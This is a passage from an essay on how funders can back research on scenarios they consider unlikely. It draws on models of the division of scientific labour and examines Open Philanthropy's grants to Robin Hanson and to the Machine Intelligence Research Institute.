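Kitcher also gives a condition for splitting a field between two theories when exactly one is true. Let q₁ and q₂ be the credences in the favourite and the rival. If everyone works on one theory, the field gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the field splits, it gains a smaller amount, u₂, when the true theory overcomes its remaining problems and the false one doesn't. With enough people on each theory, this happens with probability p. Splitting is better when

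p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose p is 80% and u₂ is 60% of u₁. Dividing both sides by u₁ leaves 0.48 on the left. The right-hand side is 0.4 at odds of 70 to 30, so the field should split, but it rises to 0.8 at 90 to 10, where everyone should work on the favourite. With these values, the rival deserves support only if the field's credence in it is above 26%. A funder therefore can't cite Kitcher to justify backing every unpopular idea, especially one it gives a 10% chance.

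### Can the desire for credit divide the work?

Geology was lucky that du Toit persisted, but a field would do better not to rely on stubborn individuals. Kitcher asks what would happen if researchers cared only about winning a prize, and everyone on the successful approach had an equal chance of getting it. The favourite is more likely to succeed, but its researchers have more competitors, so some would switch to the rival. In the bottom row of the table, they would stop switching once 77 people were working on the favourite and 23 on the rival. The field would then have an 89% chance of success, close to the best possible 92.5% and much better than the 69.5% it gets when everyone follows the evidence.

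This doesn't work if an approach needs a critical mass of people. In Kitcher's other success function, an approach's chance of success rises slowly at first as people join, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose 25 people are enough for either approach to reach its full potential. With 70 people on the favourite and 30 on the rival, the field would be certain to succeed. But if all 100 start on the favourite, each has a 0.7% chance of the prize, and anyone who switched to the rival alone would have only about 0.14%, so nobody switches and the field keeps its 30% chance of failure.

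Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director could solve this by moving a whole team. In this example, six people who moved together would each have a slightly better chance of the prize than before, and others would then gain by following them, until 30 had moved. A grant can have the same effect. Paying one researcher to study an unpopular idea might achieve almost nothing, while paying six could attract the other 24 without further funding.

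Scientists compete mainly for credit, and under the priority rule most of it goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this rule divides effort especially well when a second discovery of the same thing is worth nothing to society. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, explains the argument by comparing the priority rule with a system that rewards every project according to its expected value. Both systems spread researchers across projects, but the priority rule sends more of them to the most promising one.

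Suppose two independent projects have a 70% and a 30% chance of success, however many people work on them, and are equally likely to finish first if both succeed. Both succeed 21% of the time, so the favourite has a 59.5% chance of succeeding first and the rival has a 19.5% chance. If the people on a project share its credit equally, 70% of researchers will join the favourite when any success earns credit, and about 75% will join it when only the first success does.

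The extra pull towards the favourite doesn't always help. With independent approaches and the success function from the bottom row of the table, researchers rewarded for any success would again settle at 77 to 23, with a 75.0% chance that at least one approach works. If only the first success counted, they would settle at 88 to 12, and the chance would be 73.3%. That is still better than having everyone on the favourite, but it leaves the rival with about a third of the people it should have. Kevin Zollman modelled scientists' choices in *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2016) and also reached mixed conclusions about whether seeking credit allocates effort well.

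Romero objects that the priority rule rewards a result before anyone has repeated it. In one large test, only about 39% of published psychology findings held up when researchers repeated the experiments. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen could reproduce only 11% of 53 landmark cancer studies, and other researchers had cited the studies that failed about as often as those that held up. A field might therefore spread its people well across new ideas and still have too few checking the results. This gives funders a reason to pay for a second trial when a pilot has a surprising result, since researchers get little credit for running one.

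These models also assume that each researcher knows every project's success function and what everyone else is working on, as Weisberg (2010) points out in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, argue that such assumptions are unrealistic. In their simulations without these assumptions, the original results did not hold up, and in some conditions the outcome was the opposite of what the models had predicted.

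Kitcher anticipated part of this criticism, replying that scientists often have a rough sense that an approach is overcrowded or needs more people, and that giving these judgements exact numbers is a normal simplification. But a rough sense may be too inaccurate to produce the right split, so funders shouldn't expect competition for credit to draw enough researchers to neglected ideas. Funders can help by publishing what they fund, which gives researchers some of the knowledge that scientists in the models already have.

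Competition can also fail because of herding, where people crowd onto an approach because others already use it. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* describes work by the economists Brock and Durlauf, who found that a field can get stuck on an inferior theory if theories become more attractive as more people adopt them. Strevens's *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) also examines how the priority rule can fall short.

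### Can researchers share too much?

Researchers who care only about the truth can also abandon a good idea too early. Zollman showed this in simulations published in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains them with an example about doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know the old drug works half the time, but they don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. It actually works 50.1% of the time. Each doctor starts with a random credence that the new drug is better and prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better. She then updates her credence on her own results and those of the doctors she communicates with. This is a type of bandit problem, named after slot machines whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing them.

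The doctors already know how well the old drug works, so they learn nothing new by prescribing it. If they all come to prefer it, they stop getting evidence about the new drug and never discover their mistake.

Because the drugs differ so little, this can easily happen. In a batch of 1,000 patients, the new drug has about a 46% chance of succeeding in fewer than half. Suppose one doctor gets only 480 successes. Anyone who sees this result will switch to the old drug if they were less than about 54% confident in the new one. If ten doctors all share their results, all ten will see the bad batch. If they form a ring and each shares only with two neighbours, three will see it, and the other seven may keep testing the new drug long enough to correct the error.

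Zollman found that groups with fewer connections reached the truth more often, while groups with more connections reached it faster. According to Weisberg, when groups of ten did reach the truth, the fully connected ones were about five times as fast as those connected in a ring. Zollman also found that starting with strong opinions helps researchers, because misleading results take longer to change their minds.

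He compared the problem to research on peptic ulcers. In 1954, an influential but flawed study convinced most researchers that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. They blamed stomach acid for ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the bacterial explanation in the 1980s. If fewer people had known about the 1954 study, someone might have kept looking for bacteria.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a wider range of values and found that limited communication helps only when the question is hard to answer. With ten researchers and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and zero when it worked 52.5% of the time. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, the fully connected group reached the truth 99.12% of the time, compared with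 100% for the ring, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds rather than 20.

Work on an unlikely scenario often involves few people and little data, so it may fall within the range where the effect appears. But Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that it is better to have some researchers keep testing the less popular option, while everyone shares their findings, than to withhold results. An earlier model by Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran it with a 5% chance that researchers would try the option they considered worse, the ring did better. With a 35% chance, the fully connected group did better. A funder worried about herding should therefore pay for more exploration rather than restrict communication.

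### Keeping an unpopular idea alive, and when to stop

Individual researchers usually explore less than would be best for their field, because they bear the burden while everyone benefits from the results. Funding agencies can partly correct this by giving most of their money to the most favoured idea, reserving a small share for plausible alternatives, and reducing that share as the evidence improves. If laboratories need specialised equipment, it may be better to fund a few of them to work on an alternative for several years than to expect all of them to switch back and forth.

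Researchers on the unpopular approach risk their careers for a discovery they probably won't make, so a funder may need to offer them longer contracts or more recognition. These incentives could help the whole field. In *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, Kleinberg and Oren show that giving some questions or researchers more credit than they seem to deserve can make a community more productive.

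When experts disagree about which alternatives are promising, an agency could reject the clearly weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery, giving stronger proposals better odds. This would give unusual ideas a chance even when reviewers prefer familiar ones. Agencies also have to tell each other what they are funding, or each may assume that another is supporting the alternatives.

Stubbornness, biased reasoning and distrust between groups also preserve alternatives in simulations, but they can make a temporary disagreement permanent. Separating teams for a limited time is safer. For example, the Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams work in isolation on its images of a black hole and compare their results only at the end.

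Continuing to test an inferior option also has a downside. Suppose 10,000 people a year get a disease and the standard drug cures half of them. A rival drug has a 10% chance of curing 60% and a 90% chance of curing 40%. Giving the rival to 500 patients for a year would mean 40 fewer cures on average. If the trial shows which drug is better, there is a 10% chance of 1,000 extra cures in every later year, or 100 a year on average, so the trial is well worth it. But if the rival fails and doctors keep giving it to 500 patients a year for another 30 years, they will cure 1,500 fewer people and learn nothing useful.

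Ethics may rule out even the first trial because, under a widely accepted principle, doctors should enrol patients only if they are uncertain which treatment is better. Other people can also exploit a disagreement. For example, the tobacco industry funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

All these models assume that researchers with the same evidence would agree on which option was better. Michelini and Osorio (2025) drop this assumption in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* They simulate 30 researchers whose approaches each combine ten choices. The researchers may value the same approach differently because they have different aims. For example, one climate scientist may want to predict global averages, while another may want to model a particular region.

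Moderately diverse groups eventually did better than uniform ones by their members' own standards, but only if all the researchers communicated with each other and shared every approach they tried. This included the approaches they rejected, which were sometimes what another researcher needed. Uniform groups were ahead for the first 30 to 40 rounds, so this sort of diversity might not help a field with an urgent deadline.

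When Michelini and Osorio judged everyone by a single correct standard, diverse groups never did better than uniform ones. So two foundations that both want to save as many harvests as possible can't use their work as a reason to differ over what counts as a good grant. Their work is more relevant to funders with different moral worldviews. For example, a health funder and an animal welfare funder might each benefit from seeing the proposals the other turned down.

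### What carries over to funders?

A funder, too, can pay for work on a scenario it thinks unlikely. A foundation that is 90% sure its valley will dry out can fund flood-tolerant rice without contradicting itself. It doesn't need to convince itself that floods are likely or look for staff who think so. A research field may need stubborn believers because nobody can assign people to neglected ideas. But Kitcher also imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who can send scientists wherever they would be most useful, and a foundation has similar control over its own budget.

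The funder should still publish how likely it thinks floods are alongside the grant. Otherwise, other funders may assume that it expects floods and count that as evidence, which is a worse mistake than counting a real opinion twice.

The comparison with science is weaker when it comes to learning. Zollman's doctors learned about the new drug by prescribing it, so they could disagree for a while and then agree. The foundation can't learn from its rice trials whether the valley will flood, so it may have to keep dividing its money for decades without reaching the agreement that makes temporary diversity worthwhile in science.

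Researchers can also return to an idea that they wrongly abandoned. They neglected the bacterial explanation of ulcers for about 30 years, which harmed patients, but they could still find the bacteria afterwards. A flood, however, may come only once, and if a foundation has stopped preparing, it will be too late to start again after the harvest is lost. It is therefore more important to keep a small team and a stock of seed, provided that they could expand in time.

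Researchers in a field can also find out whether backing unpopular ideas is a good policy, because they work on many questions and see how they turn out. A foundation that prepares for one flood can't do this, but a large funder with grants for many unrelated scenarios can do something similar by checking its probability estimates against what happens. If it gives each of 30 scenarios a 10% chance of happening by a certain date, it should expect about three to happen. The chance that none will is only about 4%, so if none does, the funder has probably been overestimating the odds.

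## What happened when a funder paid for work it doubted?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which later became Coefficient Giving, made two grants for work on advanced AI and published its doubts about both. One grant supported Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who expected AI to improve through many small advances. The other went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated Hanson for years, arguing that one AI system might suddenly become far more capable than everything else.

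### A future built from ordinary software

Hanson had just finished *The Age of Em*, a book about what society would be like if computers could run copies of human brains. He wanted to do the same for a future in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of ordinary software tools, and no single company or government dominates. George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary* includes his three-year plan, which he had first written for another funder, the Future of Life Institute. In the first year he would collect models of what software costs to write and how productive programmers are. In the second he would apply them to AI close to human level, and in the third he would publish the results, perhaps as a book.

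Open Philanthropy granted $264,525 in June 2016. A year later it added $12,910 because the university had raised its charge for releasing the researcher from teaching, bringing the total to $277,435. Open Philanthropy didn't state a probability for the scenario and said only that this wasn't necessarily the most likely future. Its main concern was that it might later decide the scenario had been "foreseeably very unlikely", for instance because advanced AI turned out to be very different from other software. It accepted this risk because it wanted people to analyse many scenarios and was fairly confident that nobody else would pay for this work.

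In *AI As Software Grant*, Hanson argued that the work would be useful even if future software differed from today's. A better account of the economics of software would give people the terms to explain how they expected AI to differ, and he could adjust his analysis to match.

If he was right, the funder had less reason to worry about how likely the scenario was. Suppose the analysis does 100 units of good if the scenario happens and 30 if it doesn't. At a credence of 10%, its expected value is 37 units (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 30). If the funder later learns that the credence should have been 2%, the expected value falls only to 31.4. If the analysis were useless outside its own scenario, the same correction would reduce its expected value from 10 to 2.

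Hanson's list of publications, which runs to 2022, has no book on AI as software. The closest item is a 2020 paper with Keller Scholl on whether the United States was going through an automation revolution. Hanson describes the study in *Automation*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He and Scholl used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019. They found no significant change in the average level of automation or in the features that best predicted which jobs were automated. Jobs that became more automated didn't tend to lose pay or workers. In May 2025 Hanson added a note to a later post, *No Recent Automation Revolution*, reporting that five more years of data had changed little. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the result is a poor guide to the present.

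Hanson didn't say in either post whether the grant had paid for the study. The study measures how quickly automation is spreading, whereas the book he had proposed would have described a world that AI software had already transformed. The study may have been more useful to a funder dividing a budget between early and late dates, because it is evidence about how likely each is.

Open Philanthropy had listed three questions for follow-up: whether Hanson had found a research assistant, how the book was going, and whether his progress seemed useful. By 2025 it hadn't added any answers to the grant page. An answer to the third question could have helped it decide whether to fund similar studies of other scenarios, but Open Philanthropy never said what result would lead it to fund them.

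As a way of spreading money, the grant was reasonable given what the funder knew in 2016. It was small, the topic had no other backer, and Hanson had just finished a similar book. His scenario has had mixed success. Several companies compete to build today's leading AI systems, but those systems are large neural networks that learn from data, which is far from a gradual accumulation of conventional programs. Open Philanthropy could partly foresee this, since its technical advisers were already considering whether deep learning, the method of training such networks, might transform the world within 20 years. But it had never claimed that Hanson's scenario was likely.

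AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* is an interview from September 2019, after the three years were up. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, a forecast that looks much less plausible now, and that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk. He also gave an argument for grants like his own. He said people should begin by exploring scenarios roughly in proportion to their probability, because nobody knows how extreme a scenario's consequences would be until someone has explored it. They can then cautiously move effort towards the scenarios where more is at stake. On this view, a grant like Hanson's helps people learn how much is at stake if a scenario happens, rather than how likely it is.

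### The review of MIRI

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, later Open Philanthropy's executive director, published a critique of it in 2012. By 2016 he had become much more concerned about AI, as he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. MIRI had meanwhile turned to Agent Foundations, its name for mathematical research on how a highly reliable AI system would reason. Much of this work concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove.

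To decide whether to fund this research, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers reviewed the papers on four of these results, with two advisers reading each paper. The funder also commissioned reviews from eight outside academics. MIRI hadn't yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, so only one adviser, Paul Christiano, and one staff member, Daniel Dewey, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

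With one exception, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The funder compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for making AI safe. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years.

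MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence. Suppose the funder starts out 10% confident that the research is very valuable, and a reviewer has an 80% chance of being unimpressed if it is and a 95% chance if it isn't. An unimpressed reviewer then lowers the funder's confidence only to 8.6%, while an enthusiastic one would raise it to 31%. But a research group can always argue that its critics haven't understood it, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw no compelling alternative for assessing MIRI's progress.

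Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It thought there was a case for any amount between zero and $1.5 million a year.

The funder gave several reasons for paying anything. MIRI had studied the subject for years when few others did, so qualified judges were hard to find. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about it longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI also had an unusually pessimistic approach that could expose weaknesses in standard methods, and had just begun a second research programme closer to mainstream machine learning. Some of the money was in recognition of MIRI's writing since 2001 on how to give AI the right values, and some was to thank its senior staff for their time on the review.

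The funder expected to renew the grant after a year and to reassess MIRI in more depth after two. To keep funding MIRI after that, it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from the machine-learning programme, or "new positive impact along some other dimension". The last option meant that MIRI could meet the condition even if neither research programme succeeded.

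### From $500,000 to $7.7 million

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in 2017, sooner than planned, with a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, the grant approached the sum it had refused in 2016. It gave the grant mainly because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Its advisers' opinions, taken together, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it was now more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

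The outside academics hadn't assessed logical induction in 2016, so this review was better evidence than another opinion on the old papers would have been. MIRI (2016) also pointed out that two of the papers the reviewers disliked had led directly to logical induction. That weakens the 2016 verdict on MIRI's progress, but it doesn't show that the research would make AI safer.

How much weight a funder should give one enthusiastic reviewer depends on how many reviewers it asked. With the figures above, enthusiasm from the only reviewer asked raises the funder's credence from 10% to 31%, but finding only one enthusiast among ten independent reviewers of the same result lowers it to just under 9%. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many people it had consulted about logical induction, but it did say it had previously found nobody as well qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical research,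 so it had presumably looked for such people.

| Date | Amount | Average per year | Main reason for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $500,000 | A compromise after a mostly negative review |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | $1,250,000 | A very positive outside review |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 grant | $1,326,250 | A committee's votes |
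| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | $3,851,875 | A committee's votes |

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains how staff and outside advisers set the last two amounts. They read material from several organisations, met to discuss it, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and it repeated this sentence almost word for word in 2020.

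MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 one would provide $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. This was almost nine times the support it had received in 2016. The committee may have had good reasons, such as MIRI's growth or new work that the members admired, but Open Philanthropy didn't publish them. It also didn't return to the question of deep learning in these write-ups. If deep learning was becoming more likely to produce transformative AI within 20 years, the advisers' original objection to Agent Foundations was becoming stronger, though this wouldn't necessarily have affected their view of MIRI's newer work.

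### Which reasons supported the grants?

Open Philanthropy cited the portfolio argument, the hope of learning something, deference to other people, and reasons that have little to do with uncertainty.

| Kind of reason | Hanson, 2016 | MIRI, 2016 | MIRI, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading | More scenarios analysed, no other funder | More researchers in a small field, an unusual approach | Research very different from other work on AI safety |
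| Learning | Useful data, a model for later studies | A young programme that might improve | None stated |
| Deference | None stated | The adviser with the longest experience was the most optimistic | An outstanding researcher was enthusiastic |
| Other | A well-qualified author with a plan ready | Past contributions, thanks for taking part, shared values | MIRI's history, shared values, less worry about the signal |

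Learning is a weaker justification for the first MIRI grant than it may seem. For 2016, MIRI expected $1.6 million to $2 million from other sources, and it had at least $2.4 million in reserve. Its research would have continued without Open Philanthropy, which could have followed the results without paying. The result that changed the funder's mind also came before MIRI received the $500,000. The exploratory spending was really on the two rounds of review, which probably cost far less than the grants they informed. Paying MIRI for its time makes sense as part of that cost, since organisations will be more willing to undergo a critical review if they don't lose money by doing so.

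The deference to Christiano also calls for some caution, because he may have been optimistic before he began studying the subject. He may have worked with MIRI on earlier papers, and that possibility was one reason the funder focused on recent ones.

That leaves spreading money across approaches as the best argument for the 2016 grant. Few people worked on AI safety, they might all have been wrong about which methods would matter, and MIRI's approach was unlikely to attract conventional research funding. Because returns diminish, this argument supports each further increase less. It could still justify some growth in MIRI's funding if funding for other approaches was growing faster.

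### When a grant looks like an endorsement

Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 partly to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but didn't endorse it strongly enough to meet all its funding needs. MIRI reported this fairly, telling its supporters that the grant wasn't a full endorsement and that the reviews were generally negative.

The worry was sensible, because a grant from a well-known funder can influence other donors. If the $500,000 grant had led MIRI's other supporters to give 25% to 31% more, they would have added another $500,000. Those donors would have given more because they thought Open Philanthropy was confident in MIRI's research, when it wasn't.

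A funder that sets the size of a grant by how it will look may give too much or too little for the work itself. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was less worried about the signal a grant to MIRI would send, because it had made several more grants in the field and people were less likely to read too much into one of them. That was a reason to stop holding the amount down for appearances, but it wasn't evidence that MIRI's research had improved. A funder can correct the impression a grant gives without changing the amount by publishing its reservations, as Open Philanthropy did at length in 2016.

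In 2019 Open Philanthropy admitted that individual donors sometimes believed it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had. By then, its public explanations of the MIRI grants had shrunk to a few paragraphs that referred back to earlier explanations. A donor who saw only that the grants were growing could easily conclude that the funder's doubts had faded.

A prize lets a funder support an argument it doubts without committing to a programme. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes a competition for essays that might change Open Philanthropy's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The contest received 135 entries, and Open Philanthropy warned readers not to treat the winning essays as a guide to its settled research preferences. It also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting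 Research Institute for a forecasting tournament, to encourage challenges to the worldview behind its AI grants. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but it later recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research.

With a prize, the funder can read the work before it pays, so it doesn't have to guess whether the author will finish. But without money in advance, Hanson would probably have turned to other research, and a prize wouldn't have kept MIRI's researchers employed.

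### Why weak projects keep their funding

In business, a failing project eventually runs out of customers or investors. Open Philanthropy has pointed out that charitable projects lack an agreed goal like profit, so people with different values can disagree widely about how much the same project achieved. The people running a disappointing project can usually point to something it did well, and a funder may find it easier to renew the grant than to argue.

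Stopping also becomes harder as a funder pays for more of an organisation's budget. Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's budget rose from about a quarter in 2016 to about half under the 2017 grant and 60% in 2020. Withdrawing 60% of a budget could cost many people their jobs, while the loss of a quarter might delay some hiring. Open Philanthropy conceded, when it explained the committee, that it had struggled to understand its largest grantees in this community well enough to oversee them properly, given how much of their funding it provided.

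If a funder is reluctant to stop a project after a failure, the project may not be worth starting. The earlier example had a laboratory stage that cost 2 and a field stage that cost 20, with an expected net gain of 4 if the funder stopped after a laboratory failure. The laboratory stage fails 80% of the time, and carrying on after a failure wastes 20. If the funder has a probability s of carrying on anyway, the expected gain is 4 − 16s. A one-in-four chance of carrying on reduces the expected gain to zero, so the project is no longer worth starting.

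MIRI isn't a clear example of this failure, because Open Philanthropy never concluded that MIRI's research had failed. After 2016, though, the funder had no published test that could have led it to that conclusion. It acted on the favourable review within about a year, but it didn't report the in-depth reassessment it had planned for 2018, and its 2017 announcement gave no conditions for the next renewal. Every later change in its annual support was an increase. Good news could explain this pattern, but the same pattern would be expected if Open Philanthropy raised the grant after good news and had no agreed response to bad news.

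A funder can prevent this by deciding in advance who will judge the work, when, and what will happen if the verdict is poor. In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy could have named three outside researchers to review MIRI's machine-learning results at the end of 2018. It could also have promised to phase out its support over the following year unless at least one of them thought the programme was among the most promising in the field. Phasing out support would give staff time to find other donors or jobs, which makes it easier for the funder to keep its word.

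Writing down forecasts helps as well. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) is guidance for Open Philanthropy's programme officers on considering their reservations about a grant and their predictions of how it would turn out. If an officer had given Hanson's book a 60% chance of appearing by 2020, say, its absence would have prompted the funder to ask what had happened and whether the work he did instead was worth as much.
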